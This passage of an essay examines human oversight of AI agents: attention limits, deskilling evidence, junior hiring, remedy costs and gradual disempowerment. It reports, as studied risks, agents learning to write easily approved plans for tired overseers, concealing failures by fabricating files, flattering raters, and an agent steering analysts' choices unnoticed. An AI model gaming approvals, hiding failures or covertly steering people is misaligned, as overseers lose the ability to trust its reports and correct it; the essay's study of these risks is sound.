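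The AI Act's fines fall mainly on providers and deployers rather than on the employees they assign to oversight, so the Act doesn't directly create this problem. The rules also have benefits that don't depend on a clerk catching every error. Someone who can contest a decision can supply a fact the machine didn't have, such as a phone call that isn't in the order record. The SCHUFA judgment gave people a stronger claim to an explanation from the company that calculated their score. Cigna's patients could at least rely on the promise in their insurance plans. Without such a promise or a law, a firm could remove the human reviewer.

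Green's criticism is therefore strongest against rules that a firm can satisfy by having someone present. It is weaker where the law gives the affected person a right or, as in California, prevents the employer from using an output that nobody can support. It is harder to say whether those stronger rules reduce errors, because Article 14's duties and California's law haven't yet taken effect.

Green would rely on what he calls institutional oversight instead of individual overseers. Before using an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify its use and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review and approve that justification through a democratic process. An agency with a plan like the complaints office's would have to show in advance that its clerk can catch enough errors in the time allowed. If she couldn't, the agency would have to change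 her job, restrict the system or do without it.

This puts the burden on the people who choose the system, but testing takes time, and the result may not hold after the vendor changes the model. Agencies might also keep worse procedures because only the new system has to pass a test, so a fair test would compare it with the staff it replaces. *Automation bias in the AI Act* proposes a smaller change: the technical standards that support the Act would draw on research into how people work with AI and hold deployers as well as providers to account. Such a standard could require the office to give its clerk the order record and enough time to read it, which would help her more than a warning to remain aware of her own bias.

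## Keeping people able to oversee

The clerk can do her job well this week if she has the order record and enough time to read it. Whether anyone can do it in ten years depends on how much attention she has to spare, whether she still knows how to answer a complaint herself, and whether the firm is training someone to replace her.

### Agents waiting for people

The most detailed figures on attention come from *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), the company's study of its own staff. It draws on employment records, usage data, surveys and 17 interviews. By August 2026, the agents that employees directed in interactive sessions were working six times as many hours as the employees, but these sessions still spent about 80 percent of their time waiting for a person to respond. The title of *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention*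 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) comes from one employee's description of the job.

The 80 percent figure doesn't necessarily mean that people are overloaded. An agent that works for 15 minutes and then waits an hour for its user has waited 80 percent of the time, whether the user spent that hour answering 20 other agents or having lunch.

In the early 2000s the computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, who studied people controlling several robots, proposed a measure of how many machines one person can keep busy. They called it fan-out. If a machine works for W minutes before it needs someone, and then needs H minutes of attention, the limit is

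n = (W + H) / H.

One person can keep at most six agents busy if each works for 15 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of her attention. If a new model does the same work in 6 minutes, the limit falls to three. If she still runs six, she gets back to each one every 18 minutes, so each works for 6 minutes, gets 3 minutes of her attention and waits for the other 9. Faster agents therefore wait more, even if she never takes a break. She could eliminate the waiting by giving each agent 1.2 minutes instead of 3, but she would then do much less checking. A manager who treats waiting time as waste may encourage her to cut her checking in this way.

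Nobody at Anthropic could read everything the agents write. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that reading it would take even non-technical employees half their working week. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* gives higher estimates from the same study: 35 hours a week in sales, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research. The estimates may differ because they use different averages or groups of employees. Even if the engineering figure were ten times too high, reading would fill an engineer's whole week.

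Employees have responded by building tools to monitor agents and coordinate their work, which *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) calls "meta-work". Its share of interactive sessions rose from 10 percent in autumn 2025 to 22 percent in spring 2026. Employees also write more standing instructions, and the number of guides for agents grew from a few hundred to 8,500. Spending 15 minutes a quarter checking that each guide is still correct would occupy about four people full-time.

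These findings come from one company that sells the agents, has grown very quickly and decided for itself what counts as meta-work. It ran no experiment on attention. The median employee also spends 20 percent more time in meetings than a year ago, but Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that the company's growth accounts for part of this. The findings may be quite different at an ordinary firm with three agents and a stable staff.

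### Skills that fade and skills that never form

The best-known evidence that professionals lose skills by using AI comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the video as the doctor works. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, then did some with the system and some without. The study compares unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the change with unaided ones from the three months after.

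| Type of colonoscopy | Number | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided, before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Unaided, after it arrived | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after it arrived | 734 | 25.3% |

The 6-point drop in unaided work is unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points. But the researchers didn't randomly assign centres to adopt the AI and had no comparison group of centres without it. The patients before and after adoption were different people. The centres also did 74 percent more colonoscopies in the later period, so the doctors may simply have been more rushed.

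Lost skill alone does not easily explain the last row. Trials have usually found that AI raises detection, yet here doctors with AI found adenomas less often than the same group had without it a few months earlier. Perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas, or the doctors had become worse and the AI made up only part of the loss. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over 2,000 procedures. A doctor could form the habit of waiting for the machine's marker much more quickly, and that habit might be easier to reverse.

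Pilots are a useful comparison because they have worked with automation for much longer. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their ability to read the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even when they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognizing failed instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse on these mental tasks. This is discouraging for overseers, whose job consists largely of such tasks.

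People can also fail to acquire a skill in the first place. In a randomized experiment, Shen and Tamkin (2026, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*) asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with a Python library they didn't know. Half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without it, and the AI group averaged 50 percent while the others averaged 67 percent. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code, which is close to what a reviewer does. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

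Quiz results seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Those who asked it to explain ideas, or questioned it about code it had written, did well, and those who handed over the whole task did badly. But participants chose how to use it, so the ones who asked for explanations may have been keener to learn. The experiment was also small and used a chat assistant rather than an agent. It tested people immediately afterwards, so it is better evidence about someone's first hour with a new tool than about the effects over a career.

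Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that many worried about losing the ability to write and critique code. Their worry doesn't establish that they have lost skill, but few outsiders know the work as well as they do.

### Does overseeing wear down the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues make a stronger claim, that "oversight degrades the overseer". In their account, an agent produces more than a person can follow, so she judges its work quickly and by habit. She practises less and loses track of what the agent is doing, which makes her more likely to approve its plans. If a developer counts her approvals as successes and trains on them, the next version learns to write plans that get approved, for example with confident summaries that are easy to skim.

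Suppose an alert overseer and a tired one both approve 98 percent of sound plans, but the alert one approves 40 percent of flawed plans and the tired one approves 90 percent. Training on the alert overseer's approvals gives sound plans an advantage of 58 percentage points, while training on the tired overseer's gives them only 8. With an advantage that small, a reassuring summary could easily affect approval more than whether the plan is sound.

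The evidence varies a good deal from one step of the argument to the next.

| Step | Evidence for it | What nobody has yet shown |
|---|---|---|
| People who watch agents take shortcuts | Interviews with developers; tests of approval fatigue | How much worse they get over months |
| Working with AI weakens the skills that oversight needs | The programming experiment; the Polish study; a small study of brain activity in essay writers | The same effect in people whose main job is to oversee agents |
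| Poor approvals enter training | Developers do train on human feedback and judge agents partly by user behaviour | How much weight they give to approvals of plans and actions |
| Systems learn to get past tired overseers | Models trained on ratings can learn to flatter, and users sometimes rate harmful conversations well | An agent that became harder to oversee because of tired approvals |

Mitchell and colleagues themselves call this a potential loop. They add that an agent able to predict what its overseer won't inspect could hide its failures there. They cite tests in which agents concealed failures, for instance by fabricating files, but those tests don't show that the agents had learned what a particular person wouldn't inspect.

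Much of the evidence on skill concerns people who use AI to do their own work, and overseeing can affect skill differently. A clerk who checks each letter against the order record gets no practice in writing letters, but she practises applying the refund policy 400 times a week. It seems more likely that inattentive oversight erodes skill than that all oversight does. The pilots' results fit this narrower claim.

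One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for people to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorize actions while it works through a long plan. This is a fair reason to expect slower adaptation, but it doesn't show that people won't adapt. Another objection is that better training will make agents reliable enough to need less watching. Mitchell and colleagues answer that preference-based training depends on human approvals, so developers would have to check those approvals against some independent measure of good oversight. Planted errors could provide that measure.

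### Who will know enough to check the work

Even if today's experts keep their skills, they will retire. At Anthropic, juniors' share of technical hires fell from 27 to 9 percent, and their share of technical staff has fallen from 21 to 14 percent since early 2025. In an April 2026 survey, about a third of the company's machine-learning managers and a fifth of its software-engineering managers said they were hiring less because of AI.

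The percentages make the change look larger than it is. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* points out that Anthropic tripled in size in a year. Technical employees went from 61 to 56 percent of its staff, so their number grew by a factor of about 2.75, and the number of juniors among them probably grew by a factor of at least 1.8. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark says the company is hiring more very experienced people because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*. A company that pays well can hire people whom others have trained, but an entire industry can't do this for long.

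Evidence from other employers is mixed. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider. After allowing for shocks that hit whole firms, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 16 percent relative to other workers. Employment of experienced workers held steady. The declines were concentrated where AI automates work instead of assisting people, and they remained when the researchers left out technology firms.

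An Anthropic analysis of US survey data, published in March 2026, found no systematic rise in unemployment among exposed workers. It found signs of slower hiring of young people, but TechInformed notes that the estimated 14 percent fall is barely statistically significant and could have other causes.

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. They found that chatbots had essentially no effect on either. About 8 percent of workers had new tasks because of chatbots, including some who didn't use them. Teachers, for instance, had to work out whether pupils had used ChatGPT for homework, and other workers reviewed what AI had written.

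The Danish and American results can both be right, because an average over all workers can hide a fall among the youngest, and the Danish data end in 2024, before agents were common. The Danish study shows that AI can create checking work, but employers mostly gave the new tasks to people who already had jobs. Checking can also depend on experience. For example, a teacher can judge whether an essay sounds like her pupil because she has read many essays that pupils wrote themselves.

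A shortage of people who can check the work would take years to appear. For example, a profession might have 1,000 competent reviewers, with 33 retiring each year and 33 juniors replacing them after five years of learning the job. If employers cut junior hiring by two-thirds, the number of reviewers stays the same for five years. After that only 11 people qualify each year, and ten years later 780 reviewers are left. If employers then restored the old level of hiring, the new juniors would need five years to qualify, and by then the number of reviewers would have fallen to 670.

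This may not matter if AI reviews most of the work by then, or if juniors learn faster with AI as a tutor. But somebody still has to be able to judge how good the AI reviewers are. Informal teaching may also be declining. Shibu reports that employees at Anthropic often ask Claude questions they would once have asked a colleague, which leaves fewer chances for mentorship.

### What the remedies cost

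Mitchell and colleagues list many remedies, including breaks, rotation and regular work without AI. The table compares rotation and work without AI with a limit on agents per person and a paid training post. Its costs are for the complaints office, where checking all 1,000 letters takes 100 hours a week at $40 an hour.

| Remedy | Cost to the office | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation: 20 minutes of checking, then 10 of something else | Little if the other work is useful; $2,000 a week if it isn't | Good for watching displays, thin for reading letters |
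| Unaided work: 20 letters a week written from scratch | $200 for five hours, less $80 for checks no longer needed | Indirect, from programmers and pilots |
| A limit on agents per person | Slower or less output | The fan-out formula; no trial shows that errors fall |
| A trainee at $25 an hour for six months | $26,000, less the value of the trainee's work | Long experience in medicine and the trades; little with AI |

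The rotation schedule comes from airport security. EU rules normally limit screeners to 20 minutes of X-ray images at a time, followed by at least ten minutes away from the images. If the clerks rested for those ten minutes, the cost would cancel out all of the $2,000 a week that the firm gains from a good clerk's checks, so they could answer the phone instead. Rotation protects attention, but it won't preserve a skill unless the other work uses that skill.

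Regular unaided work looks like the best value. Suppose using the system cut a clerk's catch rate from 60 to about 47 percent, the same proportional drop as in the Polish doctors' detection rate. The office would let through 2.5 more errors a week and lose about $1,270. Spending $120 on practice would pay for itself if it prevented a tenth of that loss. The office could also use the practice letters to measure how well people do without the machine, and as fresh human data for training it. Nobody has established how much practice is enough, so 20 letters is a guess.

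A limit on how many agents one person oversees is easy to set but hard to get right, because some agents need more attention than others. The same person may easily oversee six agents that tidy spreadsheets but struggle with two that change a hospital's software. It would be better to base the limit on the time each agent needs, but a manager who calculates this from how long people currently spend will build their shortcuts into the limit.

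Only the training post adds to the number of people who can check the work. It is also the remedy a firm has least reason to fund, since the trainee may leave for a competitor as soon as she is useful. Governments already deal with this problem in medicine. In the US, Medicare pays hospitals part of the cost of training new doctors, who can then work wherever they like. Anthropic moves employees whose jobs are at risk into other roles, but protecting current employees doesn't help people the company never hired, as Wilmers and colleagues write in a passage quoted by Mint's *AI automation reshapes recruitment as Anthropic sees entry-level hiring drop to 9%*. They call for government retraining and income support. Income support wouldn't give a graduate the years of supervised practice a good reviewer needs, and retraining would do so only if it included a job.

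### Losing influence while every system has a supervisor

Even with an alert and skilled overseer for every AI system, people could still lose control of their societies, according to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people to function. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI can do this work more cheaply, institutions can operate with fewer people and have less reason to serve the public.

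Competition speeds this up, because a firm that keeps people involved in its decisions may lose to one that doesn't. Changes in one area also weaken resistance in another. Companies with few employees can use their profits to lobby for favourable laws, and AI-made media influence how people vote. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss could become irreversible even if no AI system disobeys anyone or tries to seize power.

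The complaints office shows how each step can look harmless. When forty clerks wrote the letters, they could object to a cruel refund policy, and the firm had to listen because it needed them. With one clerk checking the machine's drafts, the letters may follow the policy more faithfully than before, and the clerk may catch every error. But the firm can now ignore objections to the policy because it no longer depends on forty clerks to write the letters.

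A small experiment that Anthropic published in October 2026 shows how a machine can gain influence even when a person makes every decision. The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент* describes how 50 professional analysts used Claude Code to advise a fictional farming cooperative. They made four choices, each between two defensible options, such as measuring productivity by harvest per hectare or by harvest per unit of cost. The agent argued for an option chosen by coin toss and was not allowed to mislead the analysts. They picked that option 86 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent expected without the agent's influence. In explaining their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15 percent mentioned that the arguments came from the agent.

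No single choice was wrong, so an overseer looking for errors would have found none. If thousands of analysts used the same agent, its arbitrary preference could become standard practice. The researchers had deliberately strengthened the agent's preferences, so ordinary agents probably have less influence. Analysts who worked with the agent were also faster and made fewer serious errors. The experiment supports the idea that people can give up influence without noticing, but it does not show that a society would lose control of its government.

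Critics can point out that people don't need jobs to have power. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote and own property. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that votes and property rights depend on officials, judges and soldiers to enforce them, and that those jobs might be automated too. Their argument then requires AI to replace people in nearly every job where a person could refuse an order, which is a much stronger assumption than AI replacing most office work. A country could also pass a law to keep people in those jobs.

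If AI systems reliably serve their users, people could also ask them for warnings about a loss of influence and for help in resisting it. A citizen with a capable adviser might follow a complicated tax bill better than most people can today. Such advice would help more when ignorance is the problem than when everyone understands the danger but any firm that slowed down alone would fall behind its competitors. People would then need agreements or laws that bind all the competitors, which AI advisers might help them negotiate but can't enforce.

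For now, Anthropic's own figures count against a rapid loss of human influence, because agents that spend 80 percent of their sessions waiting for a person still depend on people. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, said in Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) that the value of Claude's research depends on the user's expertise in evaluating it. Employees with that expertise have some bargaining power. But the waiting also gives their employer a reason to try to rely on them less, and Kulveit and colleagues' argument is about what happens if the employer succeeds.
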